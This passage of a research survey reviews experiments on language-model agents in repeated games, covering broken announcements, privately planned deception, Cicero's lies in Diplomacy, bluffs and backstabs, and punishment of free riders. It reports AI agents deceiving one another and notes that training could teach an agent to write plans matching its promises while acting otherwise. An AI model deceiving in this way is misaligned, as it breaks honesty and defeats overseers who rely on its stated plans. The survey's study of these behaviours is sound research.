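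1. Each agent privately wrote down what it planned to do, what it would announce and how it would react to the others.
2. The agents made public announcements in a fixed order, each seeing the earlier ones.
3. Each agent saw all the announcements and privately chose its action.
4. The agents saw what everyone had done and earned, and rated each other's trustworthiness from 1 to 5. These ratings went into the next round's planning prompt.

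The announcements were cheap talk, and the prompt told agents to maximize their payoff. There were six games:

- In the Diner's Dilemma, players split a restaurant bill equally and each orders a cheap or an expensive dish.
- In the public goods game, each player has 5 tokens, and the pot grows by half before the players share it.
- In the Tragedy of the Commons, each player catches up to 5 fish, but everyone gets nothing if the total is above 15.
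- In the Volunteer's Dilemma, a volunteer gets 0 and the others get 1, but everyone loses 5 if nobody volunteers.
- In the El Farol Bar game, going out earns 10 if fewer than half the players go and loses 5 otherwise. Staying home earns 0.
- In Weakest Link, each player earns three times the lowest effort in the group, minus twice their own effort.

The table shows how often agents acted against their announcements in groups where every agent used the same model. The figures in brackets give the share of those cases in which the agent's private plan already differed from its announcement.

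| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | 96.7% (over 99%) | 26.7% (98%) | 98.4% (over 99%) |
| El Farol Bar | 49.3% (32%) | 36.6% (74%) | 98.6% (100%) |
| Tragedy of the Commons | 74.2% (54%) | 53.8% (89%) | 10.1% (28%) |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | 29.2% (4%) | 61.9% (44%) | 65.7% (87%) |
| Public goods | 25.5% (92%) | 19.8% (92%) | 87.6% (95%) |
| Weakest Link | 15.3% (76%) | 0% | 25.0% (75%) |

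No model was honest or dishonest in every game. Across all games and models, agents had already privately planned to break about four fifths of the announcements they broke. The clearest exception is GPT-5.2 in the Volunteer's Dilemma. A likely reason is that an agent offers to volunteer, sees that another agent has also offered, and withdraws.

Some groups became more honest over the ten rounds. In the Diner's Dilemma, every Claude agent broke its announcement in the first round, but only 6% did in the second and 12–28% in most later rounds. In the public goods game, the rate of broken announcements fell from 97% to 5% for GPT-5.2 and from 100% to 8% for Claude, while Llama's stayed above 80%. GPT-5.2's rate rose from 10% to 33% in the Volunteer's Dilemma.

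Greater honesty did not always bring cooperation. By the last round of the public goods game, GPT-5.2 agents earned 5.03 each, compared with the 5 they would have earned if nobody had contributed and 7.5 if everyone had contributed everything. They had learned to announce truthfully that they would give almost nothing. Claude agents did better, with earnings rising from 5.00 to 6.07. Lying may have declined partly because agents gained nothing from it once others stopped believing them. After the first round, the Claude agents gave one another the lowest possible trust rating.

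The published prompts don't mention that more rounds will follow, so the agents had little reason to protect their reputations. The rates might well be lower among agents that expect to meet again.

### Why a high rate need not harm anyone

In the Diner's Dilemma, five players split the bill equally. The cheap dish gives 5 points of enjoyment and costs 2, and the expensive one gives 10 and costs 8. If everyone orders the cheap dish, each player ends up with 3. If everyone orders the expensive one, each ends up with 2. A player who switches from cheap to expensive gets 5 more points of enjoyment and pays a fifth of the extra cost of 6, so they gain 3.8. The other four lose 1.2 each.

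The GPT-5.2 agents announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one. They earned 2.00 each, exactly what they would have earned by announcing the expensive dish truthfully. The Llama agents lied about as often, but they announced the expensive dish, ordered the cheap one and earned 2.99. Claude broke far fewer announcements than either and earned 2.00. The rate of broken announcements is therefore a poor measure of harm, which depends on how the listeners respond. The Llama agents rated each other's trustworthiness at only 1.07 out of 5, although they were all doing well.

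Broken promises did cause harm in the first round of the Volunteer's Dilemma. Nearly every Llama agent offered to volunteer and then left it to the others, so everyone lost 5.

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a companion study of single-round games, sorted broken promises by who would gain from them if the other players kept their promises. When any of the nine models tested could gain by breaking its promise without making the group worse off, it did so 72.9% of the time. When it could gain at the group's expense, it broke its promise 38.4% of the time. A single lying rate would not distinguish free riding from the withdrawal of a volunteer who wasn't needed.

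### Groups that mix models

Shi and colleagues also placed one agent among four agents of a different model. The table gives average payoffs in the Diner's Dilemma when the lone agent announced first.

| Group | Lone agent | Each of the other four |
|---|---|---|
| One Llama, four GPT-5.2 | 0.82 | 2.37 |
| One Llama, four Claude | 0.02 | 2.62 |
| One GPT-5.2, four Llama | 4.15 | 2.60 |
| One Claude, four Llama | 5.99 | 1.95 |
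| One Claude, four GPT-5.2 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Shi and colleagues attribute this to how the models interpret announcements. When the others announce the cheap dish, Llama treats this as a commitment and orders the cheap dish too. GPT-5.2 and Claude treat announcements as non-binding, order the expensive dish and leave Llama to pay for part of it. Hearing every announcement before making its own did not help Llama, whose payoff fell to 0.23 among GPT-5.2 agents and −0.10 among Claude agents. The gaps appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten.

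The gaps are large, but other results fit this explanation less well. When Llama played with copies of itself, it ordered the cheap dish even though the copies had announced the expensive one. Llama also rated the GPT-5.2 agents' trustworthiness below 2 out of 5, so it had little trust in what they said. When two Llama agents played with three GPT-5.2 agents, the Llama agents earned 4.38 each and the GPT-5.2 agents about 1.5. Llama may instead tend to order the cheap dish, but less so when its partners order the expensive one, which would explain the lone agent's losses about as well.

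One model can also gain without the other losing. In the El Farol Bar game, Llama agents nearly always announced that they would go to the bar and then stayed home, which left it empty. A lone Claude agent among them went to the bar and averaged a payoff of 7.40. The Llama agents earned about 0, the same as when they played only with each other.

In the first round of the Diner's Dilemma, Claude and GPT-5.2 both usually announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one. By the fourth round, both announced the expensive dish and ordered it. Their trust ratings, which measured whether announcements were accurate rather than whether anyone cooperated, eventually rose to about 4, but their payoffs stayed at 2.00.

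### What a written plan can show

A private plan is text that the model generates, and it may not reflect what determines the model's action. Shi and colleagues therefore call these plans self-reported. The prompt may also have encouraged agents to plan deception, because it asked for the intended action and the announcement separately, which could suggest that the two might differ. The software then copied the plan into later prompts, which may have made an agent that planned to deceive more likely to do so.

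In the companion study, models broke 56.6% of their promises, and most models' explanations usually did not acknowledge breaking a promise, according to GPT-5.1, which rated 20,428 explanations. This does not necessarily contradict the finding that agents plan their deceptions, because the prompts were different. The experiment behind that finding asked agents what they would announce and do. The companion study assigned the promises, told each model what it had announced, and then asked for a brief explanation of its action. A model may have taken the promise into account without mentioning it in a brief explanation.

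### Threats in a sustainability game

Promises can be about harm as well as help. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) had 20 agents built on GPT-5 mini compete for up to 40 turns. The agents built industry and armies, could attack their neighbours, and all depended on a shared biosphere that their activity used up. The researchers falsely told the agents that green energy could restore the biosphere, when it could only slow its decline. In most runs, agents could also declare whom they would attack next, or that they would attack nobody.

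The researchers counted a declaration as a lie whenever it did not match the agent's next action. By this measure, agents lied 44% of the time without permission and 65% when the prompt allowed lying. The lies took three forms:

- a bluff, where the agent threatens an attack and does not carry it out
- a diversion, where it names one target and attacks another
- a backstab, where it promises peace and attacks

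Permission to lie doubled diversions from 17% to 34% of declarations and increased bluffing by less. Backstabs made up only 0.4–2% of all declarations, but most declarations may have been threats, so this low share does not show that promises of peace were reliable.

Bhandary and colleagues conclude that deception emerged without permission, but their evidence shows only that agents' words and actions often differed. An agent might sincerely threaten a neighbour, then drop the plan because the neighbour has built up its army. Without a record of what the agent intended when it made the threat, nobody can tell a change of plan from a bluff.

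Communication had both benefits and harms. With declarations, the biosphere collapsed in 7% of runs instead of 40%, but fewer individual agents survived (35% instead of 65%) and attacks rose slightly. Survival was higher and the biosphere healthier when agents were permitted to lie. When agents were shown how truthful their neighbours had been, the overall lie rate stayed about the same, but the biosphere never collapsed. According to the abstract, information about the biosphere's current level also reduced depletion, but the detailed results suggest the opposite. When the biosphere started out large, agents with this information preserved 57% of it, compared with 73% for agents without it.

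### Cicero

The best-known case with human players is Cicero, a program that Meta built for the board game Diplomacy. Seven players each control a European power and compete for territory. They need allies to advance, but each aims to win alone. They negotiate in private and then all reveal their moves at once, and no agreement is binding.

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) presented Cicero, which combines a language model with strategic reasoning. The language model had 2.7 billion parameters and learned from more than 40,000 human games. According to Meta (2022), Cicero first predicts what every player will do, then improves these predictions by planning and chooses intended moves for itself and the player it is talking to. It writes several candidate messages based on those moves, and filters remove any that are nonsensical or inconsistent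 with its intentions.

In 40 online games against 82 people, Cicero scored more than twice the human average. The Decoder reported that the human players did not know it was an AI. Meta presented honesty as one of Cicero's strengths, and The Conversation called it "almost entirely honest".

Park and colleagues disagreed after reading the game transcripts, and their examples include all three kinds of deception. Playing as France, Cicero agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then told England that it would defend England there. Once England was convinced, Cicero reported back to Germany. This looks like planned deception, because the deal with Germany came first. Playing as Austria, Cicero attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. After a ten-minute outage, it falsely told a player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

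Cicero's design helps explain how both accounts arose. The filters compare a message with Cicero's plan at the time, but Cicero keeps revising the plan, so it can make a promise that fits the plan and later break it. This would explain the attack on Russia, but not the message to England. The remark about a girlfriend may imitate human chat, since Cicero's planning concerned moves on the board.

Park and colleagues chose their examples to show that deception occurred, so the examples do not show how common it was. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, measured its frequency in 24 later games in which people knew they would face a bot. They used software to extract promised moves from messages and compare them with the moves players made. Cicero broke a commitment in 0.76% of its messages to people. People did so in 1.2% of their messages to Cicero and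 1.5% of their messages to each other.

Cicero also sent many more messages than the human players did. Each Cicero player broke about 1.3 commitments per game and each human about 1.4, counting commitments between copies of Cicero. Only half of the broken commitments that the software flagged were real, so neither comparison is precise. Still, Cicero was less honest than Meta described, though not unusually treacherous for a Diplomacy player.

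### Can people and software detect it?

The human players in these games marked each message they received as true or as a suspected lie, and labelled the lies they sent. They suspected 14.4% of Cicero's messages and 7.1% of those from other people, although the software found fewer broken commitments per message from Cicero. By the end of a game, the human players could usually tell which players were bots, so they may have distrusted Cicero because it was a bot.

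People were poor at spotting lies. They told each other 45 lies and caught five, and 157 of their 162 suspicions about other people were wrong. They suspected 7.1% of the messages they received from each other, so marking the same share at random would have caught about three lies. They also lied more often to Cicero, in about 5% of their messages to it compared with 2% of their messages to each other. Wongkamjan and colleagues attribute this to a belief that Cicero does not hold grudges.

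The software found 71% of the broken commitments in a sample checked for accuracy. It could detect them only after the moves were known, and only if the promises were about particular moves. When a human player agreed to a general alliance and then betrayed Cicero, the software had no specific promise to compare with the player's moves.

Language model agents have not done clearly better. GPT-OSS-120B accepted the false claim about scissors and rock, which it could have checked against the rules. Some agents checked false gossip against their own experience, but a listener cannot check a promise about a future move this way. The trust ratings in *When Agents Lie* came after the software had shown every agent both the announcements and the actions. The ratings therefore show that agents can use such a record, but they do not show whether agents can recognize a lie when they read it.

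### What an honesty reward would have to observe

The simplest reward would subtract an amount h whenever an agent acts against its announcement. In the running example, an agent that promised to cooperate gets 3 − h for defecting against a cooperator, compared with 2 for cooperating. Against a defector, it gets 1 − h for defecting and 0 for cooperating. If h is above 1, keeping the promise is better in both cases.

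But the agent can avoid the penalty by promising nothing. Agents would then cooperate if they had promised to and defect otherwise, so the choice of whether to promise is the original prisoner's dilemma again. Selfish agents would honestly announce that they will defect, much as Claude and GPT-5.2 came to announce the expensive dish. A promise to cooperate only if the partner makes the same promise would solve this, because an agent that makes it cannot end up cooperating alone. The penalty would then have to depend on whether the partner made the same promise.

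A reward that compares an agent's announcements with its actions would also penalize an agent that volunteers and then withdraws because another has offered. To penalize only planned deception, the reward would have to depend on what the agent intended when it made the announcement. If developers inferred that intention from the agent's written plan, training could teach the agent to write a plan that matches its announcement and then act differently, so the plan would no longer be useful evidence. Park and colleagues describe attempts to determine from a model's internal activity whether it represents a sentence as true. Such methods could help detect false statements, but for promises they would have to predict what the agent is going to do.

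A reward that penalizes only harmful deception would also require a measure of how the message affected the listener. Wongkamjan and colleagues came close to measuring this by asking players for their intended moves before each negotiation and comparing them with the moves they made. The comparison shows when a player adopted a suggested move that was not in the original plan. They paid their players at least $70 for a game of about three hours, but few people would record their plans before every ordinary conversation with an agent.

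## Punishment of free riders

Once a group knows who broke a promise or held back a contribution, its members can withdraw cooperation or fine the free rider. Withdrawing cooperation from the whole group also hurts the members who contributed, whereas a fine targets only the free rider. Economists call the fine costly punishment if the player who imposes it also has to give something up.

### A fine that costs 1 and takes 3

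In the three-player public goods game from the first section, each player holds one unit, and each unit in the pot returns half a unit to every player. Suppose A and B contribute and C does not. After seeing who contributed, any player can pay 1 unit to deduct 3 units from another player.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone contributes | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| C holds back, nobody punishes | 1 | 1 | 2 |
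| C holds back, A punishes | 0 | 1 | −1 |

C gains 0.5 by free riding and loses 3 if fined, so free riding lowers C's expected payoff when the chance of a fine is above 1/6.

Suppose A fines C once and C contributes from then on. A and B then each earn 0.5 more in every later round. A needs two such rounds to recover the cost of the fine, while B gains from the first. At δ = 0.8, the game lasts four more rounds on average, so A can expect a net gain of 1 and B a gain of 2. Each would therefore rather leave the fine to the other, and if both wait, C keeps free riding. This is the second dilemma that punishment creates. If everyone knows which round is the last, a fine in that round brings no later benefit, so no selfish player would pay for it.

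Fines also destroy wealth, so punishment works best when the threat of a fine is enough to prevent free riding. C's free riding lowers the group's total by 0.5 a round, but a single fine lowers it by 4, which takes eight rounds of C's contributions to make up.

### Choosing to play under sanctions

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, tested whether language models would choose a system of fines and rewards and pay to run it. Seven copies of one model played 15 rounds, each in three steps:

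1. Each agent joined either a group with sanctions or a group without them.
2. It received 20 tokens and chose how many to put in its group's pot. The software multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally among that group's members.
3. It received another 20 tokens. In the group with sanctions, agents could spend these on one another. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient 1, and each token spent on punishment took 3 from the target.

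The prompt explained the rules but gave the agents no goal. Agents could not talk to each other, and the software reshuffled their labels every round, so they could not take revenge on a specific agent that had punished them earlier.

Each agent earns 52 a round if everyone contributes everything and 40 if nobody contributes. If all seven choose sanctions, an agent gets back only 0.23 of each token it contributes, so it gains 15.4 by keeping all 20. If each of the other six then spends one punishment token on it, it loses 18, which makes free riding unprofitable. To deter free riding with rewards alone, the others would have to give a contributor at least 16 tokens more than a free rider.

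The last column of the table is calculated from these rules. A reward only moves a token from one agent to another, while each punishment token destroys four tokens. Without punishment, an average contribution of c would therefore produce an average payoff of 40 + 0.6c, and any shortfall is due to punishment.

| | Average contribution | Chose sanctions | Punishments per reward | Average payoff | Lost to punishment |
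|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 46.8 | 4.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0.50 | 41.4 | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0.05 | 45.7 | 2.9 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 | 48.1 | 0.2 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70.5% | 0.88 | 37.0 | 10.6 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 41.5 | 5.2 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 42.9% | 0.22 | 43.7 | 1.9 |
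| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 0.08 | 43.5 | 2.1 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 | 39.8 | 3.4 |
| People | 18.3 | 92.9% | 1.66 | – | – |

The first four models, which do not reason at length before answering, reached high contributions and sustained them. Their agents always contributed more than 5 tokens. The contributions of o1-mini fell to zero, and those of o3-mini at low and medium effort stayed near 10 tokens whatever happened. o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort swung between cooperation and defection, but the researchers could afford only one run of each.

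Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that reasoning models often fail to sustain cooperation, which agrees with Li and Shirado's results. With o3-mini, however, contributions rose from 9.3 to 12.6 as reasoning effort increased, but payoffs fell from 43.7 to 37.0 because the agents punished more. At high effort, they earned less than if nobody had contributed or punished.

GPT-4o hardly ever punished, so it earned the most even though three other models contributed more. This doesn't mean punishment is useless, since a group that starts out cooperative has little need for it.

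### Rewards, fines and the human comparison

The design comes from a 2006 experiment by Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach. Many participants at first preferred the group without sanctions but moved to the one with sanctions as the game went on. The 92.9% in the table covers only the final rounds, while the models' figures cover the whole game, so the comparison is rough.

People in that experiment punished more often than they rewarded, and every model did the opposite. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues therefore question whether the models understand deterrence. But people do not always prefer punishment. In *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners* (Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2025), players in a public goods game could reward or punish each of their partners after every round. With partners they knew to be human, people used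 46% of their opportunities to reward and 3% to punish. That is about 0.07 punishments per reward, close to the rates of Llama and DeepSeek. The two experiments had different rules, which may matter more than whether the player is a person or a model.

It is also unclear whether the threat of a fine kept the models contributing. In single runs with other settings, Llama contributed 18.8 tokens when a punishment token took away 1 token instead of 3, and 18.5 when each punishment cost the punisher 3. Its contributions barely depended on the size of the fine or the cost of imposing it. The link between choosing sanctions and contributing also doesn't show that one caused the other, since a model inclined to contribute may also be inclined to choose the group with more rules. o3-mini at medium effort always chose sanctions but contributed only about half its tokens.

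### Taking the fines away

A stronger test is to compare the same agents with and without punishment. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) proposes testing whether a group enforces a norm by removing the agents' means of rewarding or punishing one another and seeing whether the behaviour disappears.

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) made such a comparison with six sizes of Qwen 2.5, an open model from 2024. Groups of four played ten rounds with 20 tokens each, and every token in the pot returned 0.4 to each player. An agent again spent 1 token to take 3 from another. The last column shows how much more punishment an agent received for each extra token it contributed.

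| Model size (parameters) | Final contribution, no punishment | Final contribution, with punishment | Extra punishment per extra token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 9.8 | 9.5 | 0.07 |
| 1.5 billion | 13.0 | 10.8 | 0.62 |
| 3 billion | 11.5 | 9.1 | −0.01 |
| 7 billion | 15.6 | 13.6 | 0.54 |
| 14 billion | 12.5 | 10.3 | 0.41 |
| 32 billion | 8.0 | 7.5 | −0.25 |

Contributions were slightly lower with punishment at every size. In the human experiments that Teo uses for comparison, punishment raised final contributions by about 12 tokens. Punishment may have failed to raise the models' contributions partly because three of the six models punished high contributors more than low ones, which removes the incentive to contribute. Only the largest model clearly punished low contributors more.

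Some people also punish cooperators, and one explanation is that free riders who have been fined take revenge. Revenge does not explain the models' behaviour, because being punished in one round hardly predicted punishing others in the next. Two of the three models already punished high contributors in the first round, before anyone had a reason for revenge. Tests that replaced the word "punishment" with "fee" or "deduction" did not explain the behaviour either. These models are small and old, so Teo's results may not apply well to current ones. The results do show that adding a way to punish can leave a group worse off if its members punish the wrong players.

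### A fishery with no stated payoffs

In most of these games, the prompt tells agents what each choice earns. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, withheld the payoff function. Their agents fish in a shared lake and have to learn from experience how their effort affects their catch and the stock. An agent's catch is

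catch = α · effort · stock

where α is the efficiency of fishing. The remaining fish then reproduce, fastest when the lake is half full. In each round an agent's wealth rises by its catch and falls by a fixed amount for food. It also falls by γ if the agent punishes somebody and by β if somebody punishes the agent.

After fishing, each agent sees what a few others did and earned, and decides whether to punish one of them. It can also learn from agents who did well (social learning). Every agent then proposes a rule for the group in plain language, and a vote decides which rule applies next. No program checks compliance, so the agents judge for themselves whether someone has broken the rule. A run ends when no fish are left or the first agent starves, so taking too little can also end it.

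The researchers first simulated simple agents that followed fixed formulas. When the researchers switched punishment off after 15 rounds, these agents depleted the fish stock faster. Stronger punishment generally helped when fish reproduced at a moderate rate, but the benefit did not grow in proportion to the punishment.

They then tested seven language models, giving each agent a selfish or altruistic starting principle, such as "Preserve the lake for future generations". When fish reproduced slowly, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o lasted longer with altruistic principles, while smaller models soon failed with either kind. When fish reproduced quickly, altruistic groups of smaller models sometimes starved because they caught too little. DeepSeek-R1 often reached the limit of 50 rounds, partly because it raised its catch when the stock allowed. Claude and GPT-4o kept to cautious rules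 and lasted about 30 rounds.

For three models, the researchers also removed social learning, the vote or both. Groups lasted an average of 16.2 rounds with neither, 17.6 with social learning alone and 27.1 with the vote alone. If each condition had the same number of runs, the overall average of 21.0 implies about 23 rounds with both. Voting on a rule helped most, and social learning may have reduced its benefit by leading agents to imitate whoever had just caught the most.

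Punishment was available in all these language model runs, so the experiment does not show whether language model agents would have done as well without it. The evidence that punishment protects the lake comes only from the formula-based agents.

### Punishing those who do not punish

One answer to the second dilemma is to fine players who leave punishment to others. In the worked example, B saves 1 by not punishing C. If A can respond by taking 3 from B, B does better by punishing C whenever the chance of being fined is above 1/3. But A loses another 1 by fining B, so the other players would again prefer to leave the fining to A.

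In a 1992 model, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson ended this regress with players called moralists. Moralists cooperate, and they punish defectors, players who fail to punish defectors, and players who fail to punish those non-punishers. A moralist who stops punishing is therefore punished by the others. The same mechanism can sustain almost any behaviour, including behaviour that harms the group.

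Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, gave these strategies to eight agents built on Llama 3 70B, which then played a Diner's Dilemma. Some agents were moralists, some punished only defectors, one cooperated without punishing, and the rest were "reluctant cooperators", who defect until somebody punishes them and cooperate from then on. Agents tended to copy the strategies of those who earned more.

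When the prompt left the size of the punishment to the model, reluctant cooperators took over. When punishment reduced the punished player's payoff by three or six times as much as the punisher's, they disappeared, and moralists and ordinary punishers replaced them. This supports the calculation that a fine has to be large enough, but not the claim that moralists are needed. Once everyone cooperates, moralists and ordinary punishers earn the same, so chance determines which of them spreads. Moralists took over completely at the higher punishment in one starting population and at the lower punishment in the other starting population. Each combination was run only once.

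The prompts in that experiment told agents whom to punish. Horiguchi, Yoshida and Ikegami (2024) left this to the agents' discussion in *Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language*. Seven GPT-4 agents took a test worth about 50 points and could cheat to gain about 30 more. They then talked about the scores, and any agent could give up 20 points to take 90 from another. Their prompts set each agent's levels of boldness and vengefulness.

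According to the abstract, the agents developed a norm of punishing those who fail to punish cheating. The examples in the results show nearly the reverse. In two of ten runs with bold and vengeful agents, almost everyone cheated, and agents punished those who had punished cheating because they saw such punishment as disrupting order. In two other runs, an honest agent punished a cheat and a second cheat retaliated. These agents did enforce a norm, as Boyd and Richerson's model allows, but it protected free riders.

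### Fines for mistakes

An agent that intends to contribute may fail to do so once because of a misreading or a software fault. In the worked example, the group loses 0.5 from this mistake and another 8 if both partners fine the agent. When everyone can see who held back, any fine above 0.5 would make free riding unprofitable, so a fine of 3 is far larger than necessary. At the same ratio of fine to cost, a fine of 0.6 would cost the punisher only 0.2. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources, recommended graduated sanctions, which start small and grow with repeated offences.

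Language model agents differ in how much they punish. Anagnou and Salge write that when Vallinder and Hughes added costly punishment to their donor game, Claude agents used it sparingly and scored somewhat higher, while Gemini agents punished too much and lost resources. Agents that punish by withdrawing cooperation run the same risk, as GPT-5.2 did when it retaliated at length against people in the repeated games without chat.

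Anagnou and Salge warn that a sanctioned agent might apologise and promise to improve without changing what it does. Other agents would then have to watch its later contributions before deciding whether to forgive it.

### Fines from a machine

People often resent punishment, and some retaliate, but they may react differently when the punisher is a machine. Makovi and colleagues had nearly 2,000 people play 20 rounds in groups of four. All the players were human, but the researchers told some of them that their three partners were machines. Any difference between those players and the rest therefore comes from what people believed about their partners, not from how machines play.

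| What players could see or do | Shortfall in contributions with supposed machines (95% interval, tokens) |
|---|---|
| See the group's total only | 2.4 to 4.0 |
| See each player's contribution | 1.5 to 5.8 |
| Also give rewards | 2.2 to 5.9 |
| Also punish | 1.0 to 4.2 |
| Also do either | −1.5 to 2.3 |

Rewards and punishments each raised contributions, but people still contributed less with partners who were supposedly machines. When both rewards and punishments were available, the gap was small enough to be due to chance, although the true gap could be as large as 2.3 tokens.

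The researchers' explanation is tentative, because they formed it after seeing the data. When only rewards were possible, people who received two or three rewards from supposed machines tended to lower their next contribution, as if testing how little they could give and still earn a reward. They did not do this when punishment was also possible.

The possibility of a fine mattered more than actual fines. Players who believed their partners were machines took about 4% of their opportunities to fine someone, and those who knew their partners were human took 2–3%. Because fines were so rare, the experiment provides little evidence about how people react to being fined.

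Makovi and colleagues suggest that a fine from a machine may cause less resentment because people do not attribute malice to it. It may also cause less shame. In experiments by Karpus and colleagues, people felt less guilty about exploiting an AI than about exploiting a person, so a machine's disapproval might matter little to them and its fines might deter only by their size. People may also distinguish between a program that applies a published penalty and an agent that decides whom to fine and how much. Someone who has broken a rule might prefer the program to a human judge of unknown severity, but an agent that sets its own fines on behalf of an owner could look more like a rival taking their money.
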